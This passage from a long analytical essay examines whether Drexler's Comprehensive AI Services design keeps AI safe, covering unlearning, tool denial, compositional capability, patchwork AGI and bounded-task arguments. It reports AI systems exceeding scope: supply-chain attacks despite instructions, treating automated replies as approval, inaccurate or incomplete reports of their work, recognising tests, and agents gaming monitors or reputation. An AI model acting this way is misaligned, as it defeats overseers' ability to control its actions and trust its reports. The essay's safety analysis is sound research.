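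Roland and colleagues say their retraining test models a limited adversary. The test used about half a million tokens, compared with 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. They also don't know whether the separation survives the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

*FlexOlmo* (2025) uses a modular design to let organisations contribute to a model without sharing their data. Each owner trains a component on its own documents, the developers combine the components without any joint training, and users can include or exclude each one. Models of up to 37 billion parameters scored 41% higher on average than a general component trained on public data. Excluding a component removes what the model learned from its private data, which might suit the institute's patient records. It wouldn't remove knowledge that is also in the public data.

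### Why ordinary "experts" are not separate skills

*FlexOlmo* is a mixture-of-experts model, and so are many large language models. The name suggests that they already consist of specialists, one for chemistry and another for law, which an operator could simply remove. In an ordinary model of this type, however, an expert is a small sub-network inside one layer. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the models Jin and colleagues used, has 40 layers with 256 experts in each. In every layer a component called the router scores all the experts for the current token and runs the best eight:

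output = Σ gᵢ(x)·Eᵢ(x), summed over the eight experts with the highest scores

Eᵢ is an expert and gᵢ is its weight. The router and experts learn together to predict text well with little computation. That objective doesn't reward keeping chemistry apart from law. The experts that process a sentence change from token to token and from layer to layer, and all of them rely on the same attention mechanism, which carries information between words. Roland and colleagues cite evidence that routers trained this way don't separate subjects reliably.

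In 2019, Drexler discussed an early mixture-of-experts system for translation and predicted that the boundaries between modules in such systems would be soft, because developers would draw them for efficiency and not to restrict what any part could do.

Jin and colleagues added eight experts per layer to Intern-S2, a mixture-of-experts model, to hold hazardous biology knowledge. Removing those experts lowered the model's WMDP-Bio score from 79.4% to 64.3%. Removing eight of the original experts at random from every layer instead left the score at 78.9%. This shows that deleting an arbitrary group of experts achieves little, but it doesn't rule out that some group of original experts matters.

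Moving the hazardous knowledge into the added experts took deliberate training. The method, REX, copies the experts that respond much more to hazardous text than to general text. It then updates only the copies on hazardous text, trains the original experts on general text without the copies, and rewards the router for keeping the two kinds of text apart. In the biology experiments, the copies' share of the routing weight on hazardous text rose from 17–27% to 65–76%. Developers then remove the copies and run a light round of RMU, an unlearning method, on the remaining model.

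The table gives WMDP-Bio scores, in per cent, before and after the same 250 million tokens of instruction training.

| Model | Original | RMU, before | RMU, after | REX, before | REX, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2 | 44.1 | 78.3 | 32.4 | 42.8 |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 37.4 | 82.0 | 29.6 | 55.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9 | 29.2 | 60.8 | 33.6 | 41.3 |

REX clearly lasts longer, but the comparison favours it because its models went through instruction training with the added experts attached. Those experts absorbed much of the returning knowledge before the developers cut them out. An outsider who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts, so training it further could restore more knowledge than the table suggests. REX's low scores also depend partly on the cleanup. On Intern-S2, cutting out the experts lowered the score by 15 points, and most of the remaining fall to 29.6%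 came with the RMU step, whose effects are known to fade.

REX has a practical advantage for an operator who keeps the model on its own computers, because one training run yields both a full model and a restricted one. The developers keep the removed experts and can put them back. Restoring them raised the Qwen3.5 score from 32.4% to 80.8%.

### Leaving the skill in and denying the means

The remaining way to withhold a capability is to restrict the model's access to tools and data, without changing the neural network itself. A language model only produces output such as text. To search the web or start a laboratory robot, it writes a request in an agreed format, which ordinary software then carries out or rejects. An operator can leave the robot unconnected, connect it but require a chemist's approval for each run, or keep passwords and patient records out of everything the model reads.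 These restrictions follow the old security principle of least privilege, which gives each part of a system only the permissions its task requires.

In 2015, Drexler proposed building such limits into the interface. A specialist system would receive its task and return its result only in the notation of its field, such as a mathematical expression or an engineering specification. A molecule-design service that can return only structural formulas can't send an email, whatever the network inside it has learned.

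The main advantage of denying the means is that nobody has to understand the network. It works on any model, costs little, and is easy to reverse when a task changes. It also combines well with filtering. Filtered models can still use facts supplied to them, which is a weakness when anyone can run the model, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that this could be useful to a company that runs it privately. The company could keep hazardous facts in a separate database and connect it only for users it trusts.

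An operator can use software to deny a model a capability, but the denial fails if the software has a flaw, if someone sets a permission too broadly, or if the model reaches the same result through a different tool. General tools are the hardest to judge. Permission to run programs, for example, lets a model do whatever a program can do from that computer. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can run it without the operator's software, and so without any of the denials.

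Denying a model tools also does little to prevent harm that needs only words. If the institute disconnects its laboratory, the model can't make a harmful compound, but it may still be able to tell a person how to make one. To stop that, the institute would have to keep the knowledge out of the model or check what the model writes.

### When the useful skill is also the dangerous one

All the methods that change the network assume that someone can distinguish what the model should know from what it shouldn't. Roland and colleagues concede that clean separation may be impossible by any method where the two overlap heavily. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* gives cybersecurity as an example, because finding a weakness to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it.

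In the experiments, the damage spread to nearby subjects. Rathi and Radford's filter for medicine slightly lowered scores in biology but not in physics or the humanities. When Jin and colleagues removed hazardous biology, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57–75% of the decline on the broad academic test, though they supply only 15% of its questions. This hardly matters for a service that drafts contracts, but it matters a great deal for the institute, whose molecule-design service needs knowledge of toxicity. The same knowledge would help someone make poisons, and no filter on the training data could remove one use and keep the other.

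Filtering, like Drexler's knowledge metering, may not stop a system from inferring what it was never taught. A model that has studied how drugs bind to enzymes might predict that a new compound is lethal without having read anything about poisons. How much a system can infer probably depends on the kind of knowledge. An isolated fact, such as which mutation appeared in a particular laboratory study, is hard to deduce from anything else, but general principles are much easier to reconstruct. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suits precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training text. It seems to work poorly against tendencies such as abusive language, which a model can show without any special knowledge.

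The evidence on this point is limited because the tests mostly measure whether a model can recall facts or predict specialist text. WMDP-Bio doesn't test whether a model can plan or carry out anything. *Open Technical Problems* lists as an open question whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from training data that a filter has approved as harmless. The filtering and modular-pretraining experiments used models of at most 6.9 billion parameters, and the models most able to infer missing facts are far larger.

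In his 2019 report, Drexler responds to this difficulty by arguing that a service doesn't need to be ignorant to be safe. His example is again the translation system. He expects that training it for a single task will keep its behaviour narrow however much it knows. Broad knowledge could even improve safety, since a system that has read widely about how people judge one another's actions could predict which plans they would object to. He leaves open how many tasks resemble translation, and he warns that the same understanding would be enormously risky in an autonomous corporation bent on profit.

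This reply is plausible for a system trained only to translate. But it relies on the system's focus on its task, which belongs to premise 4, rather than on withholding knowledge. It also offers no protection from the user, because a faithful translator will translate instructions for making a poison as readily as a poem. And it is harder than it was in 2019 to infer what a service can do from its interface. Like a translation system, a general language model turns one piece of text into another, but it will translate, design a molecule or plan a synthesis depending on the instructions it is given.

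## Can a withheld capability return when services are combined?

Premise 3 is that the remaining components cannot restore a capability the operator has withheld. This could be false even if developers could perfectly keep a skill out of a single model, because several services may together do something that none can do alone.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes four agents that together produce a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, takes the request and asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D runs code to analyse trends in those figures, and Agent A turns the results into a summary. None of the four can do financial analysis alone. An operator who wanted to withhold that capability and tested the agents one at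 a time would wrongly conclude that the system lacked it.

Premise 1 relies on the same effect, since separate components can match a general system only if they can do more together than apart. A defender of services therefore can't dismiss the effect as a rare accident, and has to explain why combining components would produce useful capabilities but not the withheld ones.

### Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

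Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, expresses the problem as a rule:

{u₁, u₂} → {f}

Here u₁ and u₂ are capabilities that the operator allows, f is one that the operator forbids, and a system with both u₁ and u₂ can obtain f. To find everything that a set of capabilities leads to, one starts with the set, adds the result of every rule whose conditions it meets, and repeats until nothing new appears. Spera calls the result the closure, written cl. For two services with one capability each:

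cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

Each service passes a check for f, but the pair fails it. Better engineering of either service wouldn't help, because neither has a fault.

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new, and that security researchers have studied for decades how someone can combine permitted privileges to gain a forbidden one. Spera also measured how common such rules are. In 900 records of AI systems using several tools, taken from public benchmarks, 42.6% included a step that needed more than one capability at once. These were ordinary tasks, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a combination is dangerous. Spera works for a company and holds a provisional patent on a method for checking such rules, so an independent count would be useful.

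The rules also imply that removing u₁ blocks f only if every route to f passes through u₁. If the institute with the pancreatic cancer programme disconnects its laboratory, services that only produce text cannot mix chemicals, however they are combined, unless one of them can order from an outside laboratory. Withholding synthesis planning is much less secure, because the literature-review service can find published procedures, the molecule-design service can identify similar compounds, and together they might produce a passable recipe. Physical equipment, passwords and private data are therefore the easiest to withhold from a set of services, and skills based on public knowledge are the hardest.

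### The number of combinations

Suppose an operator has 40 services. Testing each one alone takes 40 tests, but the services form 780 pairs (40 × 39 ÷ 2) and 9,880 triples (40 × 39 × 38 ÷ 6). If each test took an hour, a tester working 40 hours a week would finish the individual tests in a week, the pairs in about 20 weeks, and the triples in nearly five years. Those tests would still miss a capability like the one in the financial example, which needed four agents, and the 40 services form 91,390 groups of four.

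In Spera's model, adding a capability never takes another away, so if all 40 services together cannot reach f, no smaller group can. A computer can check the whole set quickly if it has a complete list of the rules. Nobody has such a list for AI services, and a practical test shows only what the testers managed to make the services do. A comprehensive set would also fail the test by definition, since it can do everything, and the operator would have to go back to looking for smaller groups that are both safe and useful.

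Limiting which services can communicate reduces the work far more. The six services in the cancer programme form 15 pairs and 20 triples, but if each passes its results only to the next, there are just five hand-offs to examine. This reduction disappears if an orchestrator can connect any service to any other.

A theoretical result shows how much the design of each service matters. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, model an agent as a loop. A language model asks a computer to run a program, the output joins the record that the model reads, and the model makes its next request. They prove that no general procedure can tell whether an agent will ever request a dangerous program, for much the same reason that no procedure solves the halting problem. Real machines are finite, so for them an answer always exists, but finding it can be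 hopelessly slow. If the record holds L entries and each entry can take B + 1 values, a tester who can only observe the agent's responses may need

(B + 1)ᴸ + L − 1

observations. With ten possible values and twenty entries, that is more than 100 quintillion. Franco and Gershenson add that agents which are provably safe on their own can still behave unsafely as a group.

These are worst cases, in which one bad request is hidden among a vast number of harmless ones. An operator can choose a system that is easier to check. For example, if the molecule-design service accepts only 500 approved proteins, always gives the same answer to the same protein, and starts afresh after each job, testers can try all 500 inputs. Bounded services therefore have an advantage here over an agent with a long memory and free choice of tools, but they lose it if they exchange free text and remember earlier jobs.

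Combining agents also doesn't always produce more capability. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) tested teams on a financial task that divided into searches agents could run in parallel. A team without a central coordinator scored 0.609, against 0.349 for a single agent. The gain was only 5.6% on a set of workplace tasks, and every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent on PlanCraft, a planning task in which each step depends on the ones before. Messages between agents used up computation that they needed for reasoning. A withheld skill is therefore probably more likely to return if its parts can be done separately. Poor teamwork isn't a reliable safeguard, though, because a larger budget or a better orchestrator could overcome it. People have already obtained harmful results by spreading a task over several safeguarded models.

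### The service that builds services

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed set of services. CAIS can also add new ones, which is a more direct way for a withheld capability to return.

Drexler pictures tasks as points in a space where similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers a region of this space, and the gaps between regions are tasks that no service can yet do. When a request falls into a gap, the system sends it to a service that adapts or trains a model for the job. If that fails, a broader and slower layer of services can do AI research, searching for new designs, training methods and data. The first request for a new task therefore takes more work than later ones.

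An operator who withholds a skill leaves a gap of this kind. The mechanism cannot distinguish a deliberate gap from one that nobody has filled yet, so unless the operator adds a restriction, the first request for the missing skill will start the work of rebuilding it. Withholding a skill conflicts with the definition of CAIS, because a collection that can never do a certain task is not fully comprehensive. Drexler concedes that services could build dangerous agents "absent imposed constraints", which implies that the operator has to give up some comprehensiveness for safety.

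Suppose the institute has withheld synthesis planning, and a researcher asks the service-building service for a tool that turns a molecular structure into a list of reactions. If each service were a separately trained specialist, the builder would need a large collection of reaction data and time on the institute's computers, and staff might notice either. If the services are copies of a general model, the builder may only have to write new instructions for another copy, which takes seconds. Laboratory control is harder to restore. The builder can write the control software, but it cannot connect the robot unless someone has given it permission.

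The institute therefore has to restrict the builder. The strictest rule would let it make only the types of service on an approved list. Staff would then have to wait for approval whenever the research took an unexpected turn, which is when a service that builds services is most useful. Alternatively, chemists could review every request. If the programme generated 200 requests a week and each took an hour to review, the work would occupy five people full time. They would also have to compare each request with the tools they had already approved, because a new tool might supply the last missing part of a withheld skill.

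Software could do some of the screening. Drexler suggests that an operator might restrict the region of task space that a system can reach. He describes systems that represent a request and a service as long lists of numbers, q and k, and match them by a measure such as

similarity = (q · k) ÷ (|q| |k|)

which is close to 0 for unrelated items and 1 for items that point in the same direction. The institute could use this measure to refuse any request too similar to a description of a forbidden task. The difficulty is choosing the limit. A molecule-design service has to ask about toxicity, and those requests lie close to requests for a poison. A low limit would block much of the research, and a high one would let through requests with an unusual wording.

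A less restrictive rule would bar the builder from giving a new service any permission that the person requesting the service lacks. This would keep the laboratory out of reach with little loss of usefulness, but it would not prevent a new service from writing a recipe.

### Patchwork AGI

In these examples, a single institute controls every service. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, most groups of agents today work for a single operator, but networks of agents from different operators are beginning to appear. In such a network, one operator may withhold a skill that another sells.

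Tomašev and colleagues propose that AGI, which they define as a system that can do any task people routinely do, might first arise in this way. In this hypothesis, called patchwork AGI, a network of agents reaches that level collectively although no single agent does. They cite Drexler's services as a precedent, but they worry more about a network that reaches general capability without anyone having planned it. Developers who deliberately build a modular system have a chance to include safeguards.

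Their argument is mainly economic. The most powerful model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper specialised agents and use an orchestrator to send each job to a suitable one. Developers also give models instructions and tools for a particular field, which can make an agent better in that field and worse outside it. Common protocols, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent, let agents find and use each other's skills. If connecting agents becomes nearly free, the network could grow faster than its safeguards.

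People can also fill gaps in the network. Tomašev and colleagues count a network as a weaker form of patchwork AGI if it sets its own objectives and hires human experts only for narrow jobs or physical work. Withholding laboratory control from the cancer institute's AI would therefore achieve little if another agent in the network could hire a contract laboratory. Having this capability would not show that the network has goals of its own.

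Tomašev and colleagues based part of their argument, now outdated, on the uneven abilities of individual models, most of which could not then complete software tasks that take a person three hours. The leading models can now complete much longer tasks. This makes it more likely that a single system will reach general capability before a network does, but it doesn't make networks safer, because networks also become more capable when their agents do.

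A patchwork AGI might arrive without anyone noticing. Developers can run standard tests on a single model before they release it, but nobody releases a network of agents, and testing each agent separately would miss what they can do together. The network's abilities might grow so gradually that there is no clear moment of arrival. Or they might jump when someone introduces an orchestrator that is better at dividing tasks and choosing agents, even though no individual agent has changed.

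Tomašev and colleagues would therefore monitor the network. The main sign would be groups of agents routinely solving problems in many fields that no member can solve alone. They would track the hardest tasks the best groups can complete and how often new collaborations produce new abilities. They would also map which agents communicate, looking for an "intelligence core", a stable cluster of agents that exchange large amounts of information. A sudden improvement in problem-solving would be more worrying if the same agents were also accumulating resources.

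This is hard to measure. Agents can copy themselves, create sub-agents or disappear, so it may be unclear whether a cluster has persisted. Advanced agents might also learn to stay just below a known alarm threshold, so Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping some thresholds secret and changing them over time. The monitoring also assumes that someone can observe most of the network, which a company with access only to its own agents cannot do.

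### Insulated markets and other remedies

Tomašev and colleagues suggest confining agents to a market separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside information through vetted gateways instead of browsing freely, and people would approve transactions or other actions before they affected the real world. Inside the market, barriers would divide groups of agents by function. For example, an agent that runs code would have to send requests to a data-retrieval agent through a slow, monitored gateway instead of calling it directly. These barriers are the remedy most relevant to premise 3 because they limit which capabilities can combine.

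Other measures would make agents answerable for what they do. Each agent would have a permanent identity tied to a legal owner, and its actions would be recorded in a log that nobody could secretly alter. It would build a reputation from its behaviour and put down a deposit of money, which it would lose if an overseer found it had acted maliciously or negligently. Independent human overseers could investigate incidents and halt activity, and automatic circuit breakers would halt it when events moved too fast for people to respond.

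Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge what they call the leakage problem. A market is valuable because its agents can affect the outside world, but every channel they use to do so could also let a dangerous capability out. Human approval may fail if agents submit more requests than people can read. Safety checks also cost money, so careful agents might lose business to careless ones. The proposal relies on several layers of defence whose failures are largely unrelated. But reputation, monitoring and investigation would all draw on records of the same interactions, so a gap in those records could weaken all three.

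Reputation is particularly easy to manipulate. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, argues that agents will learn to do so unless institutions enforce the rules, and cites a simulated economy in which 31.4% of agents became deceptive during crises. This is weak evidence, because the paper is an unreviewed draft that promotes a blockchain system as the solution, and the figure comes from someone else's simulation. The objection is still reasonable, since an agent could behave well on small jobs to gain access to an important one.

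Some of the remedies have working precedents. Stock exchanges already use circuit breakers, and operators commonly restrict software permissions and keep logs. Tomašev and colleagues also cite CaMeL, a system that controls where data may flow, so an agent that follows a malicious instruction still cannot send data to a forbidden place. But they offer no experiment on the market as a whole, and they say many of its measures still need development. Drexler points out that overseers can read what passes between components, and Tomašev and colleagues add that overseers can also slow it down.

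Funding for tests began in 2026. In June, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced up to $10 million, with four partners, for research on large groups of interacting agents. According to The Context's *DeepMind Bets on Multi-Agent Safety* (2026), the priorities include realistic test environments, such as simulated markets, and research on how collective capabilities emerge and grow. The organisers expected to choose recipients in autumn 2026.

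## Do bounded tasks keep services from acting like an agent?

A set of services that can rebuild a missing skill is less dangerous if none of them has a reason to use that skill against the operator. Premise 4 is that no component has both the motive and the means to defeat the operator. Drexler defends this premise mainly by arguing that the components lack the motive. He says a system optimised for a bounded task has no use for long-term plans, so it never forms the instrumental subgoals that make Bostrom's agent dangerous.

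Drexler's argument relies partly on Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis. If almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, a superintelligent system can have the goal of finishing one short job. Drexler thinks people find this hard to accept because the intelligent beings they know are animals. Animals exist continuously, learn from their own lives and have to survive between tasks, but software only has to exist while someone runs it.

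Training is also supposed to keep services from acting like an agent. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote a long summary of Drexler's 2019 report, compares it to designing vehicles. Designers build a racing car for speed or a bus for carrying passengers, rather than one vehicle that does everything. If training scores a system only on its translations, a plan to escape from the computer never improves the score, so training should eliminate the machinery for making such plans.

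### What a deadline rules out

Suppose the institute with the pancreatic cancer programme gives its molecule-design service T minutes and scores the candidates it has returned by then. The service could spend s minutes getting hold of a second computer, which would double its speed for the rest of the job. It would then do 2(T − s) minutes' worth of work instead of T, so the detour pays if

2(T − s) > T, which means T > 2s.

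If a service needs ten minutes to obtain a second computer, doing so helps in an hour-long job, where it completes 100 minutes' worth of work instead of 60. In a fifteen-minute job, it completes only 10 minutes' worth instead of 15. The service never gains from a plan whose benefits arrive next month, because its score is final by then. Likewise, it has a reason to avoid being switched off during the job, but not afterwards.

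According to Shah's summary, a service may still adopt a subgoal that helps before its deadline. A deadline therefore removes the long-term motives Bostrom describes but not the short-term ones. It also protects less as systems become more capable. A service that could obtain a second computer in one minute would benefit from it in any job longer than two minutes.

Drexler's definition of a service limits its resources as well as its time, which would rule out the second computer. But something has to enforce that limit. If the operator's software does, the protection comes from withholding, which is premise 2. Premise 4 adds something only if the system itself is disinclined to exceed its limits, and that depends on its training.

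### Learning and planning on the job

Drexler's plan to release services as fixed software depends on separating learning from acting. In reinforcement learning, a training program rewards a system for good results and adjusts its parameters. The finished system then acts with those parameters frozen.

Shah objects that this misses the case safety researchers usually worry about, in which the trained system learns or plans while in use. A system with frozen parameters can still do this if it has an external memory, or if it learned to plan during training. Two years later, Shah held this objection more strongly. He argued that a system trying to take over the world would make a plan, read textbooks on the relevant subjects, and act once it was confident of success, rather than learn by trying and failing. A related worry is mesa-optimisation, in which training searches for a system that scores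 well and may find one that itself searches for ways to achieve a different goal.

Frozen models now learn and plan during a job. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a test in which OpenAI's models had to obtain one administrator's credential from a well-defended simulated company network. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours, and the model formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built its own tools as it worked.

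AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no human team was defending the network. The models were also following instructions, so the result isn't evidence of disobedience. But the task required long and inventive planning even though it was narrow and had a definite end, so giving a system a bounded task doesn't guarantee that it can't plan.

### Systems that exceeded their scope

AISI has measured whether such systems stay within their limits. It defines cheating as an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action that a model takes to achieve its task's goal. *AI's alarming new skill* (Axios, July 2026) reported AISI's finding that every model in its cybersecurity tests tried to cheat at least occasionally. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests.

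In September, AISI published results for a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra. Supply-chain attacks tamper with software that other people rely on, and the test counted how often a model completed one against simulated targets outside its assigned scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that this happened in 29.2% of runs for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. When AISI reworded the instructions to restrict the model explicitly to a list of local systems, GPT-6 Astra still sometimes completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

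GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. So an operator who relies on a service to ask before exceeding its task would also need someone to answer properly.

Customers would presumably see far fewer attacks than AISI did, because AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block this kind of activity. The model may also have behaved differently because it recognised signs of a simulation. For premise 4, however, the absence of filters is useful, because the premise concerns what a component is inclined to do and a filter would hide that.

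Models have also gone out of scope when they had access to the real internet. In another exercise, AISI compared seven models on two simulated networks over 122 runs and gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the simulated network. The prompt named the systems that were in scope, but the agents had no explicit instructions on how they could use the internet, which AISI identifies as a possible cause.

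OpenAI's own test ranked its models in the opposite order. The company built it after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The test checks whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the intended scope. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none, according to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra (2026). GPT-6 Astra also received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, according to its system card.

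Both sets of results could be correct. Developers can correct a failure they have already seen, but a different situation may then bring out another. AISI considers it an urgent open question how to find failures that no earlier model has shown. Finding no failures on one kind of job is therefore weak evidence about another, which is a serious problem for an operator with dozens of different services.

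OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

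Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* (2026) reports that the same model had become better at finishing complex tasks and showed less of what OpenAI calls "model laziness", the habit of stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to find the balance between staying in scope and pushing through obstacles.

This trade-off matters for Drexler's argument that optimisation should keep a service on its task because doing anything else is wasteful. If training rewards completed tasks, going past a limit isn't wasteful when the limit prevents the system from completing its task. Optimisation can therefore make a system more focused on its task but less careful about how it does it.

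The later results don't settle whether bounded tasks keep models in scope. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. Its system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), rates the model as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but more likely to omit known obstacles when it reports on its work. The model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good results harder to trust. AISI's December test measured the model's capabilities and doesn't report how often it acted out of scope. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access. That restriction limits what the models can do whether or not they are inclined to stay in scope.

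### How far these models differ from Drexler's services

A system trained only to translate accepts one text and returns another, with no opportunity to attack anything in between. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), by contrast, presents a single model for legal assignments, financial workbooks, scientific research and code. Such a model has learned to work through many steps with tools, so it has practice at getting around obstacles. A few sentences in a prompt often define its scope, and it has to interpret them.

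The evidence therefore counts against a broader version of Drexler's claim, that giving any capable system a bounded task is enough to keep it within bounds, but it doesn't refute his claim about narrowly trained systems. The models in these tests had a definite objective, and their behaviour is consistent with having no other goal. They exceeded the scope of their task to finish it, much as the molecule-design service would take a second computer to meet its deadline.

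The narrow version may be true but cover few of the systems that operators use, because developers now adapt general models to jobs that Drexler expected specialist systems to do. The institute could still train a specialist model for molecule design that has no language ability or tools. His argument would apply quite well to that model, but much less to a copy of GPT-6.2 Astra instructed to design molecules.

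### A set of services with no consistent goal

Even services that each stay within their task might still act together like a single agent, if their contributions added up to the pursuit of one goal. Drexler considers the case for expecting this very weak, and his reply starts from a theorem about rational choice.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions of consistency, the agent chooses as if it assigned each outcome a number, called its utility, and picked the action with the highest expected utility:

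EU(action) = Σ p(outcome | action) × u(outcome)

Here *p* is the probability of an outcome given the action, and *u* is the outcome's utility. One condition is transitivity, which means that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C.

Drexler points out how little the theorem requires. A system that never acts meets its conditions, as does one that values all outcomes equally. So does one that acts only once, because it has no chance to contradict itself. A rational system therefore need not be a relentless maximiser with plans for the world, though the theorem can give that impression. A translation service, for example, can have a utility function that concerns only the current page.

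Even if each service is rational in this sense, the services as a group may not be. For example, the institute asks three services to rank three research plans. One ranks them by cost, another by speed and the third by patient safety.

| Service | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A | B | C |
| Speed | B | C | A |
| Patient safety | C | A | B |

The institute decides by majority vote. A beats B by two votes to one, because cost and patient safety both rank it higher. B beats C with the votes of cost and speed. C beats A with the votes of speed and patient safety. A utility function for the whole set would therefore have to satisfy

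u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A),

which is impossible, because u(A) cannot be greater than itself. This is Condorcet's paradox, named after the French mathematician who described it in 1785. Each service has a perfectly consistent ranking, but the set has no ranking at all.

Drexler adds that services can compete for a task, or one can criticise another's proposal. Game theory also shows that rational agents acting separately may reach a result they all like less than some alternative. A single agent maximising their joint interests would avoid that result. Drexler regards these failures of cooperation as an advantage for the operator.

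### Why the circle gives limited protection

The example proves that a set of rational services need not maximise anything, but such circles are fairly uncommon. Three services can each rank three plans in 6 ways, which gives 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations, and 12 of these produce a circle. If all combinations were equally likely, 5.6% of votes would produce one. Copies of one general model would probably rank the plans alike, which would make circles rarer.

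The institute can also choose a procedure that never runs in a circle. If each service gives every plan a score and the institute adds up the scores, the total is

U(plan) = u₁(plan) + u₂(plan) + u₃(plan).

U is a utility function, and a set of services that always picks the plan with the highest total is maximising it. An operator has good reason to prefer this procedure, because a research programme that keeps switching plans wastes money.

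An orchestrator with one goal removes the circle as well. It can treat the three rankings as advice and choose by its own ranking. It can also get whichever plan it prefers without overruling anyone, by setting the order of the votes, even if all three services vote honestly. If A faces B first and the winner faces C, C wins the final vote. If B faces C first, A wins the final vote, and if C faces A first, B does.

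Services can also agree about means when they disagree about ends. Suppose three services vote on plans A, B and C, which all need more laboratory time. A majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so no plan beats both others, but all three services vote to keep the laboratory. Instrumental subgoals are useful for many final goals, so services with no common goal could agree on them. A set of services that maximises nothing as a group could still resist losing the laboratory, if the services have any influence over that decision and care about the outcome beyond their own jobs.

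Drexler concedes that linked services might come to behave like an agent. But he expects harmful interactions between services to be routine, so researchers would have plenty of experience with such interactions before the systems became very powerful.

### The overseer

In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argues that a capable set of services will need a component much like this orchestrator. Ngo, who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, accepts that training can make many services naturally bounded and short-sighted, but he finds this much less clear for an overseer, a service that combines all the others to perform new tasks.

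Combining services well requires a broad understanding of the world. An overseer that manages a complex plan also has to follow it to the end, so its job may last as long as the plan. Deadlines then give little protection, because a job that lasts years leaves plenty of time for resources and survival to become useful. The overseer might also have a goal of its own, which it could pursue with every service it directs. Even perfectly bounded services would then give it the means described in premise 4.

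Ngo expects Drexler to answer that the overseer would itself consist of bounded services. In the cancer programme, one service might choose the next experiment, another assign the budget and a third check progress, with none in charge of the whole programme. Ngo thinks the main disagreement would then be about how well such a divided overseer could compete with a unified one. He suspects that some tasks are hard to divide. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he doesn't see how separate services would share that work.

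Dividing the overseer also helps only if people can tell what the parts do. Ngo points out that one could call each lobe of the human brain a service, and together they would still be an agent. Drexler's controls require each service to have a specific, known task. If training decides what the parts do and how they communicate, the institute's nominally modular system may work as a single opaque planner.

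Ngo expects commercial pressure to also make services act more like an agent. A chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice only slows the company down, so he expects its owners to eventually remove the human from these decisions. The services might then merge into one system with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo says Drexler agrees this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. Ngo still thinks superintelligent services are significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified agent, but he thinks the difference in behaviour is smaller than Drexler claims.

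### The plan maker and the plan executor

Wei Dai, another participant in these debates, asked Shah why someone couldn't make a dangerous agent by connecting a few services. Shah replied with an example of two bounded services. A plan maker spends an hour producing a plan for a long-term task. A plan executor receives a plan in progress and carries out the next step. Together they are generally capable, but Shah claimed that they would have no instrumental subgoals, because neither service pursues anything beyond its own short task.

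Wei Dai answered with the example of asking the plan maker for a plan to cure cancer. Even if the plan maker can think for only an hour, its plan could cover ten years or include steps to deceive people who might stop it. A person could read the plan and reject it, but someone in a hurry might have optimised the plan maker to write for machines, and people could not easily check such a plan.

Shah conceded he had been wrong. The subgoals still exist, but they are "one level up", in the plan rather than the service that wrote it. He felt this made them easier to deal with, though he couldn't really say why.

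Connecting the services takes very little:

1. The plan maker receives the goal and the current situation, and returns a plan.
2. The executor carries out the next step.
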